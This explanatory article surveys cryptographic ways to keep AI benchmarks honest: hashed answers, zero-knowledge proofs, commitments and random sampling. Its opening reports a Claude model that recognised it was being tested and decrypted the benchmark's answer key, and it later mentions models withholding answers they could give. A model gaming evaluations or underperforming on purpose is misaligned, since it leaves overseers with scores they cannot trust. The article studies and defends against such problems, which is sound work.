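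In March 2026, Anthropic reported leaks on BrowseComp, whose encryption was supposed to prevent them. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records that an improved detection program flagged 11 of the 1,266 problems. A team of copies of the model had answered them from benchmark material instead of doing the research. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that, in two of these cases, the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. It tried this on 16 other problems and failed.

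Anthropic corrected the scores of two models:

| Model and setup | Problems flagged | First score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | 82.62% | 82.07% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | 74.72% | 74.01% |

For the runs with several agents, Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran the flagged problems. Opus 4.6 still solved eight of its 11, and Sonnet 4.6 solved five, according to its own system card. For the runs with one agent, Anthropic marked the flagged answers as wrong, which may have been too strict.

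None of the corrections exceeds three quarters of a point, so the leaks hardly affect a comparison between the two models. But the corrections depend on Anthropic's own review of its transcripts, and an earlier version of the detection program missed cases that the new one caught. A developer that didn't check for leaks would have reported the higher scores, and readers could not have known they were inflated. According to The Decoder, Anthropic did not consider the behaviour a security problem, because nobody had told the model to restrict its search. It did urge researchers to treat the integrity of tests as a continuing contest with the models being tested.

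*CapBencher*, another method presented at ICML in 2026, is meant to reveal leaks through the score alone. The owner writes questions that each have several correct answers and publishes one of those answers, chosen at random, as the official one. With two correct answers per question, even a perfect model should match the official answer only half the time. A score well above 50 percent is strong evidence that the model has had access to the official answers.

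This method detects large leaks but can miss small ones. On 1,266 questions, 11 leaked answers would raise a perfect model's score by only about 0.4 points, which is less than the standard error of 1.4 points at a score of 50 percent. Weaker models can also benefit from larger leaks without being detected. A model that solves 60 percent of the questions without leaked answers would score about 30 percent, so leaks could add almost 20 points before it reached the 50 percent ceiling.

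### How Hashmarks works

Bricman was concerned with questions whose answers are dangerous, such as those that test a model's knowledge of biological weapons or cyberattacks. An ordinary public benchmark would give attackers those answers, but testing only in private could slow development and reduce trust. Bricman borrowed a solution from password systems. A website stores a hash of each password, hashes whatever a visitor types and compares the two hashes, so it never needs to store the password.

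The protocol has four steps:

1. Each expert writes questions and hashes the answers with a deliberately slow hash function, using the question as the salt. The experts send their questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the questions that the other experts wrote, without the hashes. The experts answer the questions they can, hash these answers in the same way and send them back.
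3. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered or on which the hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes. A developer can then give the questions to a model, hash its replies and count the matches.

The auditor can check that the experts agree without reading any of their answers. This gives some protection against bad questions, although it can't catch a mistake that all the experts share. An outsider can't catch one either, because a correct reply that doesn't match a wrong reference answer looks like any other mismatch.

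A reply must match the reference answer exactly, because changing a single character changes the whole hash. Bricman suggests asking for the standard name of a chemical, or for its structure in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. Even SMILES needs an extra rule for choosing one version, since "CCO" and "OCC" are both valid ways to write ethanol. BrowseComp avoids this problem by using a language model to judge whether a reply means the same as the reference answer, but a model can't judge that from a hash.

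### What a guess costs

Developers need the salt in a hashmark to hash their models' replies, so it has to be public from the start, unlike the salt in a commitment. An attacker can therefore hash candidate answers until one matches.

The public salt still prevents an attacker from hashing a long list of likely answers once and looking up every question's hash in the resulting table. Password crackers use a compact form of such a table, called a rainbow table. With the question as the salt, the same answer has a different hash for every question, so the attacker must hash the list again for each one.

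Beyond that, the protection comes from making each guess slow. If there are N candidate answers, each hash takes τ seconds and the attacker has m processors, then trying them all takes

T = N · τ / m

and finding the right one takes half as long on average. A million candidates at one second each take 11.6 days on one processor and 17 minutes on a thousand.

Bricman proposes a much slower setting of argon2id, a hash function that people use to protect passwords. With 128 passes over 100 mebibytes of memory, it computes about one hash per minute on one core of a consumer processor. The large memory requirement makes it harder to speed up guessing with specialised chips. The table gives the time needed to try every candidate for a single question:

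| Candidates | 1 second each, one processor | 1 second each, 1,000 processors | 1 minute each, 1,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 1 second | 1 minute |
| 1 million | 11.6 days | 17 minutes | 17 hours |
| 1 billion | 32 years | 11.6 days | 1.9 years |
| 1 trillion | 32,000 years | 32 years | 1,900 years |

A million candidates are too few to keep an answer hidden, even if each guess takes a processor one minute. A thousand processors could try them all in about 17 hours, which would cost about $670 at an assumed price of 4 cents per processor-hour. If the answer is the title of an English Wikipedia article, there are about seven million candidates, and the same processors could try them all in five days.

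The slow hash also slows scoring for honest users. Scoring 500 replies at one minute each takes more than eight hours on one core. But an attacker who wants all 500 answers must run 500 separate searches. With a million candidates per search, this would take a thousand processors almost a year.

### Guessing with a language model

These times assume that the attacker doesn't know which candidates are likely, but a language model can rank them. If a model answers a question correctly in 5 percent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, there is a 99.4 percent chance that at least one of 100 attempts is right. Hashing all 100 replies takes 100 minutes on one core at Bricman's slow setting, and a match shows which reply is correct.

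Bricman foresaw this attack and acknowledged that slow hashing and salting were the only defences. Bricman also argued that a hashmark only has to be a less attractive source of answers than the alternatives, and that a model that produces the right answer in 100 attempts already had some of the knowledge. The second point is weak where the answers are dangerous, because without the published hash the attacker couldn't tell which of the 100 answers to trust.

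Another of Bricman's arguments, that hashmarks would be of little use for training a model in dangerous skills, is now weak. Bricman reasoned that a reply is either entirely right or entirely wrong and that every check is slow. But developers now routinely train reasoning models with right-or-wrong rewards, and a thousand processors could check 1.4 million replies a day if each check took one minute.

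Bricman shows that even a protocol that revealed only the number of correct answers could expose the answer key. An attacker could change one answer and resubmit the set, and if the total fell, the old answer was correct. The coin-flip attack on a hidden leaderboard also uses scores to reveal the answers.

A public list of questions about weapons can draw attention to particular lines of research, and an obvious attempt to hide the answers may make people more curious. Bricman suggests mixing in harmless questions as false leads. But if only 10 percent of the questions are sensitive, a model could score 90 percent without answering any of those, or 10 percent by answering only those, so the total score would be a poor measure of the danger.

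A hashmark is safest when the answer is long, has one agreed spelling, and is hard to guess even with a good list of candidate answers and a strong model. A SMILES string for a large, obscure molecule might qualify, but yes-or-no answers, multiple-choice letters, dates, small numbers and most names do not. Bricman's paper proposes the design without testing it, so it leaves open how many useful questions would still meet these requirements as models improve.

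Even for suitable questions, a hashmark only lets developers test their own models. A developer can claim a perfect score without running the test, or hide a high score that would worry regulators. The model might also fail to give answers it could have given. Bricman speculated that zero-knowledge proofs might one day let developers prove their scores.

### P4Bench replaces the answer key with a proof

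P4Bench applies such proofs only to the answers. Zhao and colleagues publish the problems, and a developer whose model has solved one submits a proof that the answer is correct. Anyone can check the proof without learning the answer. The benchmark uses two kinds of problem whose answers can be checked with a short calculation.

The first is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The solver has to make a logical formula true by choosing "true" or "false" for each variable. A tiny example is

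(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

One solution is a = true, b = false, c = true. To prove this with a zk-SNARK, the developer first needs the check in the form of equations. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, the three parts of the formula become

- (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0
- a(1 − c) = 0
- bc = 0

Three more equations, a(1 − a) = 0 and the same for b and c, ensure that every value is 0 or 1. Cryptographers call such a system of equations an arithmetic circuit. The zk-SNARK proves that the developer has values that satisfy all six equations, without revealing the values.

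The formula also has the solution a = false, b = true, c = false. A hashmark made from the first solution would reject this one, but P4Bench can accept either because both satisfy the equations. An outsider who doubts the test can read the formula and the circuit, and there is no hidden reference answer that could be wrong.

Proofs of this kind take relatively little computation to produce. *SettleFL* (2026), which describes a payment system that uses zk-SNARKs, explains that the amount depends on the number of equations. A SAT problem with 100 variables and 430 clauses of three variables each needs roughly 960 equations, one per variable and two per clause. A proof covering a large language model's entire computation would have to account for billions of multiplications. Zhao and colleagues report that producing and checking P4Bench proofs was practical, and that the results distinguished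 between frontier models of different ability.

The second kind of problem is the discrete logarithm. The solver receives a prime number p, a base g and a target h, and must find an exponent x such that g^x leaves the remainder h when divided by p. Checking a proposed x is easy even for very large numbers, but finding a correct one can be extremely hard.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

The example below uses a discrete logarithm with small numbers to show how someone can prove they know an answer without disclosing it. The method is Schnorr's proof, which is older and simpler than the zk-SNARKs that P4Bench uses.

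Let p = 23, g = 5 and h = 8. The secret is x = 6, because 5^6 = 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. Both sides know p, g and h, but only the prover knows x.

1. The prover picks a random number, r = 3, and sends t = 5^3 mod 23 = 10. ("Mod 23" means the remainder after division by 23.)
2. The verifier picks a random challenge, c = 4.
3. The prover sends s = r + c·x mod 22 = 3 + 24 mod 22 = 5. The calculation uses 22 because the powers of 5 repeat after 22 steps.
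4. The verifier checks that g^s and t · h^c leave the same remainder. The left side is 5^5 mod 23 = 20. The right side is 10 × 8^4 mod 23 = 20.

The two sides agree because g^s = g^(r + cx) = g^r · (g^x)^c = t · h^c.

The verifier has good reason to believe that the prover knows x, because a prover who could answer two different challenges for the same t could also calculate x. If the challenge had been 5 instead of 4, the correct reply would have been (3 + 30) mod 22 = 11. Subtracting one reply from the other gives 11 − 5 = (5 − 4)·x, so x = 6. A prover who doesn't know x can prepare a valid reply to one challenge in advance and hope that the verifier picks it. Here that works about once in 22 tries, but real systems choose from so many challenges that the chance is negligible. The prover must use a new r every time, because anyone who sees replies to two different challenges with the same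 r can calculate x by the same subtraction.

The verifier has seen only t = 10, c = 4 and s = 5, and could have produced these numbers without the prover. The verifier could pick c = 4 and s = 5 first, calculate that 5^5 leaves a remainder of 20 and 8^4 leaves a remainder of 2, and then choose t = 10 so that t × 2 = 20. Since anyone can make up such a record without knowing x, the record can't reveal x. The live exchange was convincing only because the prover had to send t before seeing c.

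*Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) gives the formal requirements. Completeness means that an honest prover with a valid secret convinces the verifier with probability extremely close to 1. Soundness means that if the statement is false, a cheat has only a negligible probability of success. The example above needs a stronger form of soundness. Every h from 1 to 22 is some power of 5, so an exponent always exists, and the proof has to show that the prover knows it.

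A recorded Schnorr exchange doesn't convince anyone who wasn't there, so a public benchmark needs a proof that works without a live verifier. One common method is to compute the challenge by hashing the prover's first message, t, which prevents the prover from choosing t to suit the challenge. A zk-SNARK also needs no live verifier, because it is a single string that anyone can check.

### Is P4Bench contamination-proof?

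Zhao and colleagues' framework is "contamination-proof", as they call it, only in the sense that checking a score does not release the answers. Developers can still read the problems, solve them by other means and train a model on the solutions. Public SAT formulas therefore don't meet the stricter standard set in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which requires that models be able to answer the questions but unable to learn from them.

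The owner could prevent memorization by generating new problems for every test, which is easy for both SAT and discrete logarithms. But that would remove much of the need for zero-knowledge proofs. If nobody will use a problem again, the developer can publish the answer and let everyone check it. The proofs are most useful when an owner wants to compare models on the same problems over a long period.

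A valid proof also doesn't show that a language model found the answer, since a person or an ordinary program could have found it. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that modern SAT solvers can handle problems with millions of variables and clauses. Standard methods for discrete logarithms take around √p steps, or about a million for a 12-digit p, which a laptop can do in seconds. A problem that a language model can solve by reasoning is therefore likely to be easy for such a program. To rule out help from a person or program, the developer would have to prove how the answer was produced, or somebody would have to watch the test.

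Someone could also copy a proof and submit it as their own, since anyone can download the string to check it. The owner can prevent this by making the submitter's name part of the statement being proved, so that the proof fails under any other name. In the hash-based version of Schnorr's proof, the prover would hash the name together with t to get the challenge. But this doesn't stop one developer from privately giving the answer to another, who can then make a new proof.

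If a developer submits valid proofs for 410 of 500 problems, a reader knows that it had at least 410 correct answers. The proofs don't show how many attempts each answer took. They also don't set an upper limit on the number of correct answers, because the developer can withhold proofs. This makes P4Bench better for supporting a claim of high performance than for revealing a dangerous ability that the developer would prefer to hide.

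The method is hardest to extend to questions that need judgement. BrowseComp uses a language model to grade its answers, and Anthropic did the same for Humanity's Last Exam. To prove such a grade in zero knowledge, a developer would need a circuit for the grading model, and the verifier would still have to trust that the model grades correctly.

Formal mathematics is a more promising candidate, because a program can check every step of a formal proof. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) tests models on such proofs, and four models had reached 100 percent by 29 October 2026. But checking a long argument in zero knowledge can take a lot of computing resources, even for logical formulas. Showing that a formula has no solution can require a very long chain of deductions, whereas a single assignment is enough to show that it has one. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*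 reports that an earlier system, ZKUNSAT, certified 220 of 510 such chains for problems from a 2002 solver competition and exceeded its 32-gigabyte memory limit on the other 290.

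## First Proof and Anthropic's vulnerability ledger: fixing results now and revealing them later

P4Bench needs zero-knowledge proofs because its answers have to stay secret for as long as people use the problems. Someone who plans to publish a secret within weeks or months can use a commitment, which is simpler. It fixes the text now and lets anyone check on release that the text hasn't changed. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians did this with the answers to ten research questions. Since April 2026, Anthropic has done it with reports of software flaws that its Claude models found.

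### Ten questions with encrypted answers

First Proof tests whether AI systems can prove research-level statements without an expert's help. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions in *First Proof* on 5 February and put encrypted answers on the project's website. Each question came up in the research of one of the mathematicians, who had found a proof of roughly five pages or less but had never posted it online or presented it in a talk. The team promised to release the answers on 13 February and did so at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time.

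With the key, readers could confirm that the organisers had written all ten answers before anyone submitted an attempt. Eight of the questions ask for a yes or no with a proof. Without the encrypted file, a sceptic could have suspected the organisers of correcting an answer, or borrowing a step, after reading a good AI proof. The check works only for readers who saved the file during that first week, because the organisers controlled the website and could have replaced the file there.

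A published hash would have served the same purpose, but an encrypted file gives everyone the full text in advance, so the organisers only need to release a short key later. However, encryption does not always bind the sender to one text. Suppose the answer is 417, the key is a secret number from 0 to 999, and the sender publishes their sum, 950. Subtracting the key 533 gives 417, but subtracting 532 gives 418, so the sender can choose the answer later by choosing the key. Ordinary encryption programs prevent this by using keys much shorter than the text. With some popular methods, though, a cheat can prepare a file in advance that decrypts to two different texts. Publishing a salted hash of the answers beside the encrypted file would rule that out.

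Encryption also can't show that an answer is new. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, a proof nearly identical to the one for Problem 9 already existed. An archived copy of team member Martin Hairer's website contained a sketch of the proof for Problem 1, which he wrote, though AI models still failed to fill in the gaps. The organisers had also tested about 20 candidate questions on Google and OpenAI models. They opted out of having their chats used for training, but Google still kept the text for three days and OpenAI for 30.

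### Entries at the deadline

In the organisers' own trials, public models produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only those for Problems 9 and 10 were correct. Amateurs and professional mathematicians spent the week trying to do better. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) describes how one person directed two copies of Claude and OpenAI's Codex for about 48 hours. They started with Problem 10 as a warm-up and had an answer within half an hour. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the outside groups together solved only one question that the organisers' trials had not.

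OpenAI entered a model that it was still training. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it published its ten attempts at midnight on 14 February, one minute after the organisers released the answers. The account mentions no earlier hash, so the published times alone do not prove that the attempts existed before the answers were released. Copying is still very unlikely, because one minute is too short to read ten technical proofs and write ten attempts, and OpenAI later conceded that its attempt at Problem 2 was wrong. A hash posted an hour earlier would have proved that the attempts came first without revealing their contents.

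Google DeepMind left a better record for its research agent, Aletheia. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) explain that they lacked internal permission to publish before the deadline. They emailed their solutions to the organisers at 11:07 p.m., 52 minutes before the release, and published them on 18 February. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, then confirmed that the solutions had existed before the deadline. Outsiders must take his word for this. If DeepMind had posted a salted hash of the solutions before the deadline on a public site it did not control, anyone could have checked the published files against it.

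A fixed record also preserves mistakes. DeepMind ran two versions of Aletheia and meant to send both sets of solutions, but it mislabelled one file for Problem 10 and left out the other. It published the missing file later, so the email can't be used to prove that it existed before the release. The overall result doesn't depend on the missing file, because experts also accepted the solution DeepMind had sent.

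Another mathematics contest in 2026 built hashes into its rules. Ramanujan Machine, a project that uses computers to find conjectures about mathematical constants, lists each entrant's name, the SHA-256 hash of the entry and the time of submission to the second. It gives credit in order of submission. Because the organisers record the time, entrants can't backdate their work, but the organisers could.

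A hash is weaker evidence if participants can publish as many as they like. Eight yes-or-no questions have 2^8 = 256 possible sets of answers, so someone could publish a hash of each set in advance and later reveal only the correct one. First Proof prevents this by requiring full proofs. A public list of hashes under real names would expose anyone who tried it, since readers would see the other 255.

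A hash also doesn't show who or what wrote the text, so it can't reveal how much people helped a model. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented on them. For some problems, they chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that this process fell short of a controlled evaluation. Feng and colleagues state that no human intervened while Aletheia produced its solutions, and they published the raw prompts and outputs.

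### Why the released answers did not settle the scores

A valid proof can differ completely from the organisers' proof, so releasing the answers did not show which attempts were correct. The first round had no formal grading scheme. Mathematicians discussed the attempts on a public forum, and the companies consulted experts of their own.

OpenAI first believed that six of its attempts were probably correct, then reduced this to five (Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). DeepMind counted six (Problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10). Between them, the two companies appear to have solved eight of the ten questions, compared with three for public models. Better models, better software around them or undisclosed human help could explain the gap.

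DeepMind consulted at least two academic mathematicians on each problem, some of them partly affiliated with Google. They agreed on every problem except the eighth, where five of seven accepted the solution. Those seven largely agreed about the mathematics but differed on whether a vague step needed more than "minor revisions". The total of six solved problems combines the results of two versions of Aletheia. One version solved four problems and the other solved five, and DeepMind's staff picked a preferred solution for each problem. The lower figures are a better measure of how often a single run succeeds.

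Checking took a lot of work. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not on the team, told Scientific American that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Some errors were hard to find because they were deep in long calculations or came from overstating what published results had shown.

### The second batch

For the next round, the organisers ran every system themselves instead of relying on participants' accounts. They published the results on 10 June in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026).

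| | First batch (February) | Second batch (June) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions during the test | Public | Private |
| Who ran the AI systems | Participants | Organisers |
| Systems allowed | Any | Public models, alone or with open-source code |
| Check on human help | None | One uninterrupted run, with logs |
| Grading | Online discussion | Two or three expert referees per solution |

The organisers tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university-built programs that call public models. Each system ran on a fresh rented machine, received all ten questions at once and had 24 hours to answer without further instructions. The organisers turned down offers to test companies' internal models, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The second batch therefore gives much better evidence about systems the public can use, but none about the unreleased models that had done best in February.

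About 30 referees graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one, because the organisers had replaced the systems' names with animal names. The organisers also gave the referees a test for the disputed boundary between minor and major revisions. A flaw was minor if the referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix it without anyone needing to review the correction. Seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one system. The best system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

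The problems' authors had also recorded their expectations in advance, in a short statement on the novelty and difficulty of each problem. Richard Schwartz of Brown University wrote Problem 2 as a variant of a conjecture that Schwartz had already proved in print. Schwartz predicted in the statement that an AI would have to either find its own proof or recognise that the earlier paper was relevant and translate its argument. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating the earlier argument. Several solutions reused the paper's terms and labels without citing it. Because Schwartz had described this route beforehand, readers have good reason to see the three successes as skilled adaptation rather than the discovery of a new method.

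The second batch did not rely on encrypted answers, so outsiders have to trust that the organisers ran the tests as described, though they can inspect the questions, human and AI solutions, referee reports, code and logs. OpenAI and Anthropic donated to the project. The organisers spent company donations on creating the problems and assessing the solutions, and paid none of that money to the editors or directors. Problem authors had to agree not to work for AI companies until after September.

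Private questions still reached OpenAI and other model providers through the API during the test. This mattered less than it does for FrontierMath, because the organisers planned to publish everything within two weeks and never use the questions again. Each round therefore needs ten new research results, and Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician produces only a few suitable questions a year.

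### How a ledger entry develops

Security researchers usually report a software flaw to the maintainers in private and publish the details later, once users have had time to install a fix. Until then, the public cannot check a claim to have found thousands of flaws. Anthropic made such a claim in April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. It also published SHA-3 hashes of flaws it could not yet describe. On 22 May, it launched a public ledger of such hashes.

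Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how an entry develops:

1. Anthropic writes the details of a finding into a structured file and publishes the file's hash with a "date committed". The entry's status is "pre-disclosure".
2. After someone has reported the flaw to the maintainers, the status changes to "disclosed". The entry now also shows when Claude found the flaw and how severe the assessors consider it.
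3. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic names the software and the type of flaw and publishes the original file.
4. Readers can download the file, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

The file contains a description of the flaw, the steps for reproducing it, its severity ratings at the time, and a second hash that commits to a separate demonstration of the flaw. The file's fields must be sorted, with no spaces between them, so that everyone computes the same hash.

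Anthropic doesn't mention a salt in its description of the file. The hash probably hides the contents anyway, because someone guessing them would have to reproduce the whole report word for word, along with its times and identifier. But this protection depends on how long and unpredictable each report is. A random salt would protect every report equally, with almost no extra work.

An entry can also end without a published report. Anthropic marks it "withdrawn" if it retracts the finding, learns that others already knew of the flaw, or edits the file and creates a new hash. It marks an entry "duplicate" if the flaw is the same as one in another of its own findings. If either happens before the report is public, readers see only the hash and the date, so they can't tell whether Anthropic corrected a spelling mistake or retracted a false alarm.

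Anthropic's policy is never to remove a hash from the ledger, which limits its ability to hide failures. If it reveals only the claims that held up, the hashes of the others remain visible. On 2 November, the ledger had 7,349 entries, while Anthropic counted 5,087 findings reported to maintainers. If each reported finding has one entry, the other 2,262 were withdrawn, duplicates or still waiting to be reported. Outsiders can check that Anthropic follows the policy only by saving copies of the ledger and looking for missing hashes.

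### What the hashes and dates prove

If someone outside Anthropic recorded a hash on a certain day, and Anthropic later publishes a file with that hash, the file existed by that day. The "date committed" is much weaker evidence because it comes from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic (2026) says on its dashboard that the date can be earlier than the day the hash was computed or listed. The ledger received no new entries between its launch on 22 May and late August, so a hash with a June date could have first become public more than two months later. An independent timestamp would show that a hash existed by a given date.

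Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, identified 18 published findings in which maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic may have found these flaws first and reported them late, or it may have found them after others had. A hash of Anthropic's report that an outsider recorded before the fix would show that Anthropic already had the report by then, which a date from Anthropic's own files could not show.

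Once Anthropic opens an entry, the hash prevents it from quietly rewriting the report, which is useful for the severity ratings. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, among findings both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. The published file preserves Claude's original rating, so Anthropic cannot lower it afterwards to make the model look better calibrated. But readers could not tell from the hash alone that so many ratings were too high.

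Hashes can't show that findings are distinct either, because two descriptions of one flaw produce unrelated hashes. Three of Anthropic's totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, fell from October to November. Anthropic had discovered that many reported findings were duplicates of its other findings and stopped counting them, along with some withdrawn findings. Readers of the October ledger could not have spotted the duplicates among entries that were still sealed.

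A hash also doesn't show that a flaw exists, since a hash of random text looks just like a hash of a serious report. For sealed entries, the evidence of a flaw comes from people who have seen the findings.

### Human review and VulnCheck's criticisms

The dashboard for 2 November gives these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
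| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly by Anthropic | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The 94.2 percent applies only to the candidates that the firms reviewed, which are one sixth of the total. Anthropic prioritises serious findings for review, so the rate may differ for the rest. It engages the firms itself, and counts a finding as confirmed even if somebody had already reported the flaw or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. About 63 percent of the findings reported to maintainers skipped this independent check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns that the unchecked findings may include false positives.

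Garrity doubted an earlier version of the rate, 91.4 percent, because in late August the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). These counts do not refute the rate, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it only edits the file, and a real flaw can go unrepaired for months. The experience of Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, is a better reason for caution. Garrity recounts that Mythos reported five findings in curl, of which one was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false. Five findings are too few to estimate an overall rate, but they show how far a single project's experience can differ from the average.

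Garrity also complained that the published numbers did not match. In August, the dashboard reported 421 patched flaws, more than twice the number of fixed entries in the ledger. Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before it publishes full details, and a patched flaw could stay listed as "disclosed" during that time, which may explain some of the difference. Outsiders cannot check this because the ledger does not name the affected software in "disclosed" entries.

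Anthropic says progress is slow because people must review the findings, which takes longer than producing them. The totals support this. At the launch in May, Anthropic had 23,019 candidates and had reported 1,596 findings. Over the next 164 days, it added about 91 candidates and reported about 21 more findings each day. Garrity accepts that human work is the main constraint and expects other organisations to face the same problem.

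Reporting and patching also cause delays after the first review. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because of limited capacity. Maintainers then need time to patch the flaws, and had patched about one in eight of the findings reported to them.

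These delays also keep readers from checking the hashes. First Proof's organisers released their answers on the day they had named. Anthropic's policy sets a general limit of 90 days but allows extensions and exceptions, and a hash cannot force the company to publish the report. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) found that in June ten findings had already passed the limit without publication and 168 more were due to reach it within a month. Garrity called the ledger "a meaningful first step" but said its value would depend on whether Anthropic followed through.

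## NoCherry: random inspection of a private test set

The owner of a hidden benchmark who wants to keep using it can show outsiders only a sample, because test items lose most of their value when developers can read them. Waiting doesn't solve this problem, as it does for reports of software flaws, which Anthropic can publish once users have installed the fix.

FrontierMath shows how many errors a test set can contain when few people see it. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7 percent of the problems were faulty, and in October 2025 its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* put the known uncorrected errors at 2 percent. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the June revision, the figure had reached 42 percent of the original 350, according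 to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

Epoch AI has made twelve problems public. Even if all twelve are sound, they are weak evidence about the rest, because an owner can choose its best items to publish. A random sample of 35 of the original 350 would have contained about 15 faulty problems, compared with the two or three implied by the 7 percent estimate, although the outsiders who received it would still have had to recognise the faults.

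An owner who draws the sample in private can repeat the draw until the result looks good. An outside auditor could draw it instead, as in TRUCE, a system for private benchmarking, but then everyone else has to trust the auditor. Digital files are also easier to change than physical samples. NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Use Cases* gives the example of a blood sample from athlete number 47, which can only have come from that athlete. But a benchmark owner who is asked for problem 47 could correct it before handing it over. The owner therefore has to commit to all the items first, and the random choice has to come afterwards from a source that neither side controls.

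### PeerBench's supervised exams

Cheng, Wohnig and colleagues proposed such inspections in *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) as part of PeerBench. Their plan is to run AI benchmarks like school and university entrance exams, with secret questions and supervision. Contributors write private tests and a program to score them, and a central server records a commitment to both. Each registered model answers each test once. At least three randomly assigned reviewers rate each test from −1 to 2. As new tests arrive, the server retires old ones and publishes them with the models' answers and the reviews.

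The ratings affect how much a test counts towards a model's overall score:

weight = max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation/100))

Here quality is the average rating and reputation is the contributor's score. A test with top ratings from a contributor with a reputation of 200 has a weight of 2. Another test by the same contributor still has a weight of 0.6 if reviewers rate it 0. Reviewers gain reputation when their ratings agree with the consensus, which could discourage a reviewer from reporting a flaw that everyone else missed. In the full design, contributors and reviewers also deposit money that they lose for misconduct.

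While a test is in use, reviewers see small random portions of it as images. This makes copying harder but does little to stop a model that can read images. A public source of randomness determines which portions they see. PeerBench only sketches this step, and its central server keeps the records. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) turns the sketch into a full protocol called NoCherry and divides the record-keeping among several servers. Glinka and Wolff had also worked on PeerBench.

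### Random values from the League of Entropy

NoCherry takes its random values from a randomness beacon, a public service that issues values nobody can predict or influence. It uses quicknet, a beacon network of the drand project. A group of organisations called the League of Entropy runs the network's nodes. Every three seconds the nodes jointly sign the number of the current round, and the hash of the signature is the random value. Each round number has only one valid signature, so the nodes can't produce several and pick one. Anyone can check the signature with the network's public key.

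Each node holds a share of the signing key, and a signature requires a minimum number of shares. The minimum was 12 of 22 nodes in October 2023, according to drand (2023). Twelve colluding nodes could reconstruct the key and calculate every future value, but they could not change any. drand's *Join us as a partner!* describes the League as 15 independent organisations. If those 15 had run all 22 nodes, some would have run more than one, and six organisations could have held the 12 shares needed.

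The software can also fail. *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) describes a serious vulnerability that entered the code in June 2024. A League member reported it in February 2025, and the developers released a fix a day later. McClurg is confident that nobody exploited it on a major installation, because an attack would have been immediately obvious.

### From commitment to inspection

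Suppose an institute has 1,000 private problems and agrees to open 10 percent of them for inspection. Under NoCherry, it would proceed as follows:

1. The institute hashes each problem, then hashes the result again with a fresh 32-byte salt. This gives 1,000 salted commitments.
2. It lists them in a file with the sampling rate, the name of the beacon and the number of the current beacon round, called the anchor round. It signs the file.
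3. It sends the file to several servers that independent organisations operate. The servers receive the hashes but not the problems.
4. Each server records the arrival time and accepts the file only if the beacon has not yet issued the value for two rounds after the anchor.
5. When that value appears, each server calculates which 100 problems it selects. The server then returns a signed receipt containing the file, the arrival time, the beacon value and the selection.
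6. The institute discloses the 100 selected problems and their salts.
7. Anyone with the receipts and the problems can check the result.

A server makes the selection by combining the beacon value with the hash of the signed file to get a seed, then using it to shuffle the list. NIST describes the same basic procedure for other uses of beacons, in which the user publishes a statement S of what will happen, waits for the random value R, and uses Hash(S, R) as the seed.

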